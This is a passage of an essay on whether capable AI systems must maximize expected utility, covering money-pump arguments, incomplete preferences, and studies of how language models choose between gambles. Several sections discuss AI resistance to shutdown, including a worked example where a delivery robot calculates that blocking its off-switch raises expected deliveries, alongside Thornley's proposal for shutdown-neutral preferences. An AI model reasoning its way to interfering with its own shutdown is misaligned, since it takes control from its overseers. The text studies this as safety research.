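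This example depends little on the independence axiom. A robot that followed Buchak's risk-weighted rule would violate independence, but it would still prefer a smaller chance of being switched off, other things equal, because her rule respects stochastic dominance. Omohundro's warning could therefore be right even if capable machines do not maximize expected utility.

### Yudkowsky's two pennies

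In January 2008 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published two blog posts about Allais. In *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people choose first between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, then between a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000. Most prefer the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Each option in the second choice gives a 34 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so this is Allais's common ratio problem, not his better-known one.

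Yudkowsky treated the usual choices as a flaw in human psychology. He wrote that Allais, working two decades before research on biases began, had blamed the theory instead. But Allais was defending the choices as reasonable, not interpreting an experiment that later psychologists understood better. Tversky, who helped found that research, had also doubted that the choices were simply errors.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that "There is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way", by which he meant reasoning with probabilities and expected utilities. Suppose a woman who makes the usual choices has a 34 percent chance, decided by a die roll, of reaching the first choice, and otherwise gets nothing. A switch determines which option she will receive if she reaches it, and it starts at the certain $24,000. Before the roll, she pays a penny to set the switch to the larger prize. If she gets through,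 she pays another penny to set it back. Whatever the die shows, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Some readers answered that certainty has a value of its own. In his second post, *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky replaced the dollars with human lives, so that someone who sets the switch and then resets it has sacrificed lives for nothing. He explained in a comment that an agent comparing changes in its prospects has to count the step from 33 to 34 percent exactly as much as the step from 99 percent to near certainty. A reader, Lee, objected that nobody faces such a choice often enough for the long run to matter. Allais had said the same to Marschak, but it is not a good reply here, because the woman loses her pennies in a single game.

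A better reply is that a sophisticated chooser would foresee resetting the switch and never pay the first penny. The two-penny scheme therefore works only on people who don't anticipate their own choices, and a highly capable AI system is unlikely to be so shortsighted. Gustafsson's later schemes, which charge a fee at the start, are harder to avoid through foresight.

Yudkowsky's posts were about how people should choose, but other writers applied the lesson to agents in general. A couple of years later, *Why you must maximize expected utility* cited his money pump as a reason to accept the axioms. It concluded that anyone with "a consistent direction" in which they try to steer the future must be an expected utility maximizer.

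### Parkes and Wellman's machina economicus

Without relying on money pumps, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2015) as an attempt to build "a synthetic homo economicus", which they called *machina economicus*. On this view, the theory's failure to describe people hardly matters, because engineers can still use it as a specification. They decide what a system should optimize and then try to make the system optimize it.

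In Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview about the article, Parkes said that machines might fit economic theories of rational behavior better than people do, but that many problems are too hard for any machine to solve exactly. Researchers had just produced a program that played a restricted two-player form of poker perfectly, but this took decades of work. In Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots*, Parkes added that AI "may deviate from rationality in its own ways, differently from people". Economists might therefore need new theories to describe it.

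Human violations of the axioms create a further problem for this approach. Parkes described assistants that learn what their users want by watching what they choose, and he warned that these choices may differ from "what your preferences should be". If an assistant managing Claire's savings copies her preferences, it will violate independence on her behalf. If it corrects them, its designers need the same justification that decision analysts and governments need when they overrule someone's attitude to risk.

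### The Arbital pages

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction he wrote for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He began by asking how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason with probabilities when nobody had seen one. He answered that an agent whose behavior does not fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would do strictly better by the agent's own standards.

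In one of his examples, which involves no gambling or dealer, Robert runs a hospital and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten machines, he saves one life instead of thirty. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

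Another example shows why probabilities should not add up to more than 1. Someone gives a coin a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky offers this person 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple. By their own numbers, the offer is worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples,

so they give up an apple and are certain to get only 0.8 back.

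Neither example supports the independence axiom. Robert's results are certain, and the coin example assumes that the person already multiplies values by some weight and adds them up. To argue for independence, Yudkowsky used the switch again, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. He accepted that people may value the feeling of certainty, and that this does not fit the expected utility formalism. But he thought a minute of reassurance was a poor reason to give up a chance at another $4 million, if that money would have improved one's life enough.

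He also wrote in a footnote that nothing in the introduction was a proof, and that the real argument, as far as he understood it, was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, any rule for acting on observations either matches what a Bayesian would do with some starting probabilities or performs worse than a rule that does. But the theorem compares rules by their average loss in each possible state of the world, so it assumes the averaging over known chances that Allais disputed. It is therefore more relevant to Ellsberg's problem than to Allais's.

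Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a related page, makes a more careful prediction. No real system can be perfectly consistent, because checking everything would take too much computation. For example, an AI might give a theorem a 40 percent chance of being true, then think of a lemma that would help prove it and give the two together 45 percent, although two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone. The page therefore predicts only that people won't be able to name in advance any large violation that an advanced system will commit. If a violation is simple enough for people to foresee and harmful enough to matter, the system could also have foreseen and removed it.

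According to the page, human violations are normal for a mind with shifting drives, and psychologists can easily produce them in the laboratory. But even a person with such a mind may decide to stop after noticing that they have spent $150 on taxis to end up where they started.

### The argument in four steps

These texts differ in detail, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. *The theorem.* An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if it ranks its options by expected utility, for some utilities and probabilities.
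2. *The cost.* An agent that violates the axioms will, in some possible situation, waste resources or let others exploit it, and so do worse by its own standards than it could have done.
3. *The bridge premise.* By the time an AI system is highly capable, some process will have removed faults of this kind, at least where removing them costs less than leaving them.
4. *The prediction.* Highly capable AI systems will therefore behave, at least approximately, as if they maximized expected utility.

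Omohundro combined the first two steps when he said that an agent must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation. The two steps need separate support because, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, exploitation does not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Support for the second step has to come from money pumps and similar arguments, which have their own assumptions.

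The prediction also does not specify the system's utilities. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an argument that goes further and concludes that advanced AI will consistently pursue certain favored outcomes.

A critic of Omohundro noticed the need for something like the third step. *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans to test his claim that almost any AI would have the drives he described. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, people should have these drives too. But people aren't expected utility maximizers. Financial traders perhaps come closest, and they try to maximize expected money only at work. Omohundro could reasonably reply that people can't rewrite their own minds, but then his prediction depends on a process that corrects the system, not just on its intelligence.

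### Three bridge premises

The texts describe three such processes, which would remove different faults and can fail for different reasons.

Omohundro relied on *self-repair*, in which the system inspects its own design and removes whatever makes it lose by its own standards. A thorough system could remove faults that have not yet caused a loss. But the argument works only if the system can change itself and chooses the repair that the argument predicts. If Claire were a program, she could instead make herself stick to her plans, which would remove the dealer's opportunity and let her keep the preferences that Allais defended.

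The second process is *selection in training*. Developers train many AI systems by strengthening behavior that scores well, and Arbital suggests that such training would discourage paying a cent to set a switch and another to set it back. The system doesn't have to understand the axioms or want to be rational. However, Omohundro's bird shows the limits of this process, because training resembles evolution more than self-repair. It can remove only faults that lower the system's score during training. For example, if developers score a trading program after each trade, they may never penalize a preference that causes losses only across several trades.

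In the third process, which Parkes and Wellman describe, *designers build to the norm*. This route is the most direct and the easiest to understand, since engineers already write programs that maximize an expected value. But it depends on what the designers think is rational and what they can compute. Designers who agreed with Gilboa and Schmeidler could build a system that follows the pair's worst-case rule, and it would by design make the choices Ellsberg described.

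Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that the prediction doesn't depend on any one process. Developers will probably have to optimize a system heavily to make it powerful, and a powerful system will probably go on to optimize itself. Developers could avoid both only by getting a powerful system from known algorithms run on a great deal of computing power, and then preventing it from changing itself or creating other agents. Having several routes makes the bridge premise more likely, but it helps with a particular fault only if at least one process would detect that fault. Arbital lists a possible loophole, in which a type of optimization produces a very capable system but overlooks some form of inconsistency.

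### How the step differs from the one Friedman and Savage took

In 1952 Friedman and Savage also used the axioms to predict behavior. Their prediction relied on the assumption that people rarely act against principles they accept. Later experiments and Savage's own answers to Allais's questions are evidence against that assumption.

The AI argument doesn't need this premise, because it relies on losses rather than approval. If a program wastes fuel by driving in circles, its designers have a reason to change it, whether or not anyone finds transitivity appealing. In this respect the argument is closer to Friedman's 1953 claim that firms whose habits happen to maximize returns will prosper. It is stronger than that claim in some ways, because a firm or a person may never find out that a habit causes losses, while developers can test a program on millions of invented choices, compare its answers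 and retrain it. Many human violations persist because nobody compares the conflicting choices, and a program that examined itself could make that comparison.

Friedman and Savage, however, could observe the people they were making claims about, whereas Omohundro was predicting the behavior of self-improving systems that did not yet exist. His argument also shares a weakness with the appeal to selection, since Cubitt and Sugden had shown in 2001 that agents can violate most of the usual axioms without becoming money pumps. If a violation causes no loss, the arguments from loss give no reason to expect it to disappear.

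### What does the prediction owe to the 1950s?

The normative defense of expected utility may have made the AI prediction possible. If economists had taken Allais's examples to refute the theory as a standard for rational choice as well as a description of behavior, they would probably not have kept *Homo economicus* as an ideal for others to apply to machines. Because Marschak, Savage and later Tversky and Kahneman distinguished how people should choose from how they do choose, Omohundro could admit that people violate the theory and still expect AI systems to follow it. Yudkowsky relied on the same distinction when he treated the usual choices in Allais's examples as evidence about human minds and not about the theory.

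The other reading is that the prediction rests on its own premise about exploitation, and only a theorem comes from the earlier period. Omohundro supports this reading, since he set aside the axioms as other people's opinions about rationality and tried to argue from vulnerabilities instead. Arbital likewise says that a process could remove wasteful behavior even if no one recognized that behavior as irrational.

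The second reading describes the logic better, but it understates how much Omohundro drew on the normative defense, which also used arguments from exploitation. De Finetti and Raiffa had both made such arguments, and Raiffa had applied them to Allais's own lotteries forty years before Yudkowsky's switch. Omohundro treated these losses as something that would cause a machine to change, whereas earlier writers had used them to persuade people.

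The bridge premise also affects how much the prediction depends on the norm. The dependence is greatest in Parkes and Wellman's version, where the designers choose expected utility as the ideal to aim for. The self-repair version requires only the system's own view of what counts as a loss. The version based on selection in training doesn't require anyone to have a view of rationality, only a score that falls when the system violates the axioms.

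## Since 2018: objections to the prediction about AI, and the replies

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah argued that any behavior is compatible with the prediction that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. Later critics turned to earlier steps in the argument for the prediction, asking whether an agent has to satisfy the axioms to avoid losses and whether anything will make AI systems avoid such losses.

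### A utility function for any behavior

Shah imagined an observer who knows what an agent would do after every possible history. The observer gives the agent one point whenever it does what it would have done anyway, and nothing otherwise. Take a toy robot that can only spin or stop. Its program makes it spin first and then do the opposite of whatever it did last:

| History so far | Points for spinning | Points for stopping |
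|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Spin | 0 | 1 |
| Spin, stop | 1 | 0 |

The robot earns three points over three steps, and any other sequence of actions would earn fewer. It therefore maximizes utility, though nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything. The same construction works for a program that pays a penny to flip Yudkowsky's switch and another to flip it back.

If nothing in an agent's world is uncertain, an observer sees only that the agent produced one history and not others, and can always rank that history first. The axioms seem to rule out more behavior than they do because most of them concern lotteries. Tversky raised the same problem of redescribed consequences about people in 1975.

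Shah disputed only the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system pursue goals. He treated whether people are likely to build systems with goals as a separate question.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered whether a stricter definition of outcomes would save the prediction. He used Yudkowsky's example of the traveler who pays $150 to go in a circle. The traveler may like round trips if outcomes are whole histories, but the money seems wasted if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment.

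But snapshots exclude some sensible goals. A writer may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Snapshots also don't clearly show that the traveler wasted his trip, because he comes home older and with new memories, so he isn't in quite the same state. An observer who calls the trip a waste has to decide which differences matter, and can't derive that from a theorem. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions but kept his main conclusion, that formal consistency is a poor way to predict behavior.

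The prediction does rule out some behavior once someone knows what a machine cares about. If a delivery robot cares only about parcels and fuel, driving in a circle is a mistake, and the axioms limit how it can trade parcels against fuel under risk. But the axioms give no reason to expect that the robot will care about parcels.

### Inconsistent preferences inside the machine

Grace thinks Shah's construction shows only that consistency never rules out a behavior. Consistency could still make some behaviors much more likely than others. An observer may be able to invent preferences that fit what a machine does, but if the machine's actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change.

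Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend, when the $5 membership had longer hours. The program may simply prefer accepting deals, but if it prefers the user to have a good membership and more money, it has failed by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to correct this behavior.

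Grace expects most corrections for inconsistency to change a machine's preferences only slightly. If it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It will also stop undoing its own work, so it will pursue its existing goals more effectively. She therefore thinks pressure toward consistency is also pressure toward goal-directed behavior.

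She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people are still "insistently incoherent on the Allais paradox" after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure may also have no effect on a machine, because the machine may have nothing like preferences or, like Machina's version of Claire, may find no conflict among the preferences it has.

Her reply answers the charge that the prediction is empty, but it makes the prediction depend on what happens inside the machine, which an outside observer can't infer from its behavior.

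### Do agents need complete preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the claim that violating the axioms leads to losses. Writers on AI had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent either maximizes expected utility or follows a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found none that proves this. Betting theorems show that a bookmaker can profit from someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

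A critic replied in the comments that every theorem has assumptions and that plain-English summaries usually leave some out. The critic also proved a small theorem that an agent's preferences contain no cycles if it puts a price on every possible swap and no series of swaps can return it to where it began with less money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is far from enough to establish expected utility. Putting a price on every swap also assumes completeness. By the end, the two agreed about what the theorems establish and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had misdescribed them.

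Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

A dealer can try to exploit the gap. Suppose a machine owns the egg and a dollar. The dealer offers the album for both, and the machine accepts, since it doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. The dealer then offers the egg for the album, and the machine accepts again, ending up with the egg but without the dollar.

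However, the machine could have refused either offer without acting against a preference. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

The policy would be a poor defense if it sometimes required the machine to choose an option it liked less than another available one. Thornley shows that this can't happen to an agent that has transitive preferences and knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, leaving only C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A, by transitivity. Turning down A could then only have led to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

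This is an advantage over McClennen's resolute chooser, who sometimes has to carry out a plan against a present preference. But the policy still lets refused options affect a later choice, which violates Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability. That is a serious objection to the policy as an account of rationality, but it matters less to a prediction about machines, because a programmer can make a machine store and use a list of refused options even if doing so is irrational. If the policy works, it also casts doubt on Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume complete preferences.

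In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable but skips any that was worse than an alternative at an earlier point. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Looking ahead is not enough without considering those earlier alternatives, since Petersen also shows that one standard method of working backward from the last choice can fail agents with gaps in their preferences.

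### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), offered the main argument that gaps are costly anyway. Wentworth had earlier written that incomplete preferences do no harm, but a colleague changed his mind. In the example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
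|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they may be stuck with mushroom even when two swaps would get them pepperoni.

They can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of these vetoes. Suppose that without an agreement they would get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. John lets through enough changes to move 20 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy, and David lets through enough to move 20 points from anchovy to pepperoni. They now get mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 50 percent and pepperoni 20 percent. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 1.7 and David's from 2 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell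 conclude that a system with gaps like these has a reason to fill them, by a contract or by changing itself.

The conclusion depends on how John and David trade. They refuse every swap they have no preference about, and they consider future offers when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and also assume that John and David expect the same offers. Petersen's agent can accept swaps it has no preference about. If it foresees both offers, it can plan to go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without a contract or any change in its preferences. The pizza example is therefore good evidence against one way of handling gaps, but not against gaps in general.

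Gaps cause other difficulties once chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides what the owner of the egg and the album receives:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Second | Album | Egg |

Both options give an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, but the first always adds a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), argue that she must prefer the first, even though she has no preference between the two results whichever way the coin lands. An agent with gaps in her preferences therefore can't just compare options one state of the world at a time.

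Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, found a conflict with the independence axiom. For example, a program might prefer one conservation project to another if and only if it saves more bird species and more fish species on average. Project X saves four bird species and no fish, Y saves four fish species and no birds, and Z saves one of each. The program prefers neither X nor Y to Z, but it prefers a coin toss between X and Y to Z, because the toss saves two of each on average.

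The program satisfies independence, yet this preference is hard to explain by pointing to anything the toss might yield. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance forbids such preferences, and he proves that, with a rich enough range of options, agents with gaps can't satisfy both this principle and independence. His proof is a reason to find gaps philosophically awkward, but it doesn't show that they would leave a machine worse off.

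### Will anything remove the faults?

The bridge premise is now the most disputed step, especially the question of what training makes a system care about. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examined this step and the one before it. He rejected the simple argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore maximize expected utility, but he thought more modest versions might survive.

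One of his objections concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. Suppose an AI system would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to remove a risk of 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, and so on without limit. Its preferences violate continuity, but it doesn't lose for certain, since each penny buys a lower risk. A system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave like this. A con artist could not easily profit from it, because the system would have to consider whether the con artist was lying and whether its money would do more good elsewhere. Bales points out that theorists could drop continuity, or keep it only as a simplifying assumption.

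Bales is also unconvinced by the argument that developers who make AI systems capable will rid them of exploitable faults. The argument's strength depends on how much a particular fault interferes with what the system does.

Dealers who exploit people in this way are rare, but AI systems are more exposed in one respect. A trick that takes a dollar from one person is hardly worth discovering, but it is worth a million dollars if it works on a million copies of a program. The developer also has more to gain from fixing the fault, and can fix every copy at once. Faults that are easy to exploit on a large scale will probably not last long, but this gives little reason to expect the same of faults that never cost anyone much money.

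Consistency is also easier to achieve with scores. A program that stored a separate preference for every pair of 1,000 options would need 499,500 preferences, and checking them for cycles of three would mean examining about 166 million triples. Giving each option a score takes only 1,000 numbers and makes cycles impossible. This is a reason to expect capable systems to use scores, even if nobody ever exploits cyclic preferences. It is a weaker reason to expect them to maximize expected utility, since Buchak's risk-weighted rule needs only the same scores and one extra function.

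Selection can also work without a dealer. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of simple replicators with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If such cycles use up resources, replicators that avoid them tend to leave more copies.

Training by trial and error can exert a more specific pressure, because developers usually reward a high average score. Suppose they trained a program on Allais's two choices and gave it five points for 500 million francs, one point for 100 million and none for nothing. The average scores would be

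p₁: 1

q₁: 0.10 × 5 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.39

p₂: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

q₂: 0.10 × 5 = 0.50.

A program that chose p₁ and q₂, as Allais's prudent man does, would score an average of 0.39 points less in the first problem than one that chose q₁, so training would push it toward q₁. Allais had told Marschak that the long run is irrelevant to a decision someone makes once, but a program in training may face the same choice a million times, and then the average is what matters.

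This is a better argument for the bridge premise than the threat of exploitation, and it also meets part of Shah's objection. If developers score a system on how quickly it delivers parcels, training will discourage driving in circles, so a preference for one exact history is unlikely to survive. However, the argument supports consistency only in pursuing what the developers scored. If they scored each program by its worst result in a hundred attempts, they would reward caution instead. And a system that learns by imitating people may learn to make Allais's choices. The prediction then depends more on how companies train their systems than on what rationality requires.

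### A machine with gaps by design

Thornley has also proposed using preferential gaps to design machines that don't resist being switched off. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would give up wins to lower its risk of being switched off. Thornley's machine would have no preference between futures in which it is shut down at different times, but among futures with the same shutdown time, it would still prefer better results to worse ones.

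Suppose a robot will make 10 deliveries if its owner switches it off at noon and 20 if the owner waits until evening, and the two times are equally likely. By blocking the switch, it could raise the chance of lasting until evening to 90 percent, but the effort would cost it one delivery in either case. A robot that maximizes its expected number of deliveries compares

leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15

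block the switch: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18,

and blocks the switch. Thornley's robot doesn't mind which time comes, and blocking the switch would leave it with fewer deliveries at both. So it leaves the switch alone.

The pizza argument was partly a response to this proposal. If capable machines fill the gaps in their preferences, the robot will come to prefer one shutdown time to another and so have a reason to interfere with the switch. In a later exchange with Petersen, Wentworth added that a machine with gaps has to pick a plan, and may from then on act as if its preferences were complete. If that plan includes guarding the switch, the problem remains even though the machine would have found another plan equally acceptable.

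Petersen answered that picking a plan doesn't create a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk toward the hay today and the water tomorrow. The gap in its preferences still matters when it decides, because it has no reason to give anything up for a better chance of either one. Petersen agreed that gaps alone would not make a machine safe to switch off, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to stop it from choosing arbitrarily to interfere. Petersen's theorems also allow that if options turn up that the machine had never considered, its past choices can close some of its gaps in practice, though never all of them.

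These results apply to a machine that already has gaps in its preferences and follows the right rule. Building such a machine is a separate problem, because the usual training score is a single number and so ranks an early shutdown against a late one, whether or not the designers want that ranking.

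## Since 2023: how language models choose between gambles

Researchers can now test part of Omohundro and Yudkowsky's prediction on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, and many recent models also learn to solve mathematical problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Learning from human text could lead a model to choose between gambles as people do, including in ways that violate expected utility theory, while practice at mathematics could make it more likely to choose the option with the best average result.

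Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 25 decisions about how to spend a budget and checked whether a single utility function could explain each set. A shopper fails this test by buying basket X when Y costs less, and later buying Y when X costs less. The model's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects. But passing the test does not show that the model maximizes expected utility, since someone who followed Buchak's risk-weighted rule could also pass.

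Another early study, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, tested an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on Allais's problem. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction from most people. This looks more like error than like the prudence Allais defended.

### Larger models and human-like violations

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, collecting 100 answers to each question from each model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the usual human violation for the four largest and most advanced:

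| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amounts worded as gains or losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Overweighting of small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Choices considered separately that should be combined | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ellsberg's two urns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Ellsberg's problem, all four models always chose the known urn, both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. Some of Ellsberg's human respondents chose differently, so a model that reproduced the range of human answers would sometimes have given the minority's answer, although the researchers used a setting that makes a model's most likely answer even more frequent.

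Within the Claude family, the number of human-like results on six questions about preferences rose from one for Claude 2 to three for the small Claude 3 Haiku and four for Claude 3 Opus. Yet the larger and newer models did better on ten questions about probability and evidence, which have correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. These models were therefore becoming better at calculation but less like expected utility maximizers on questions of preference. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. Telling the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility theory helped only slightly, and giving them a detailed procedure for doing so didn't help.

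Other studies find that language models resemble people only in part. According to *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), prospect theory fits the choices of larger models better, but some models give more weight to losses and others to gains. The models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) chose as if likely events were more likely than they were and unlikely events less likely, the opposite of the distortion that prospect theory describes.

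### Models that reason before answering

Training a model to reason at length affects how it chooses between gambles more than its size does. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, described the same amounts as gains or losses, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past results. They asked each model every question ten times and compared its answers with those of an imaginary agent who always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff.

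The answers of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the theory. Order and wording strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open model and found that training in mathematical reasoning separated the two groups.

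An agent who maximizes average payoff also maximizes expected utility, with a linear utility function. The reasoning models' answers are therefore good evidence that they satisfied independence on these gambles. The conversational models' low scores are harder to interpret, because they may just reflect risk aversion. Their sensitivity to order and wording is better evidence that they don't maximize expected utility.

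People probably also would not want this kind of conformity from an adviser. A model that maximizes average payoff satisfies the axioms, but it ignores Claire's attitude to risk. In Allais's first choice, it would tell her to give up a certain 100 million francs for the lottery q₁, because the lottery pays 139 million on average.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites the result as evidence that a model's rationality depends on how its designers build it. For independence, however, the test was easy. Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain, and gave this as an example of a question:

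| Option | 67% chance | 33% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 |
| B | $20 | $10 |

Option A is at least as good as B whatever happens, so Allais would have chosen it too. A model can pass the test by following the instruction and respecting dominance, and could still make Allais's choices when it isn't told what to maximize. Without that instruction, the reasoning models tended to maximize average payoff, which is better evidence of how they choose by default.

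Reasoning did not remove the preference for known odds. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, closely followed average payoffs when Tak and colleagues stated the probabilities, but showed strong ambiguity aversion when choosing between a known 50 percent chance and an unknown one. A single choice like this doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because someone who thinks the two bets are equally good may take either. Bini and colleagues' result is stronger because their models preferred the known urn for both colors, but the models could still have been breaking ties. Asking Ellsberg's question with only 49 winning balls in the known urn would show whether the models give up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity.

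Reasoning models also remain inconsistent in some settings. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted their choices in realistic scenarios, and that these choices depended heavily on the scenario's language. Ge and colleagues found little effect of wording, perhaps because they used bare gambles, which look more like math exercises.

*llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a business has two sales leads, one with an 80 percent chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. Asked which to call first, a model picks the safer lead, but in a separate session it prices the riskier one higher. The author found this pattern across 25,920 calls to four models.

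A dealer could exploit such a model if it both bought and sold at its stated prices. Suppose the model owns the riskier lead, which it prices at $260, and prices the safer one at $200. The dealer offers the safer lead in exchange, and the model accepts. He then buys the safer lead for $200 and sells back the riskier one for $260, leaving the model with its original lead and $60 less. Neither the reasoning nor the training of these models had removed the inconsistency, although companies have since released stronger models.

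### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Most of these experiments use a few gambles over money. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead tested whether models rank many kinds of outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot," and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B." Because answers varied, they usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. They used a procedure that selected the most informative pairs.

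They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their statistical method, which comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until they fit the recorded answers as well as possible, and the researchers test them on comparisons they had set aside.

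Utilities predicted these other comparisons more accurately for larger models, which also gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences agreed with expected utility theory. If two outcomes have fitted utilities of 2 and 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. If the model's comparisons between this lottery and other outcomes imply a utility of 1.3, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when models had to work out the odds themselves, for instance when the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was compared with the average for the individual candidates.

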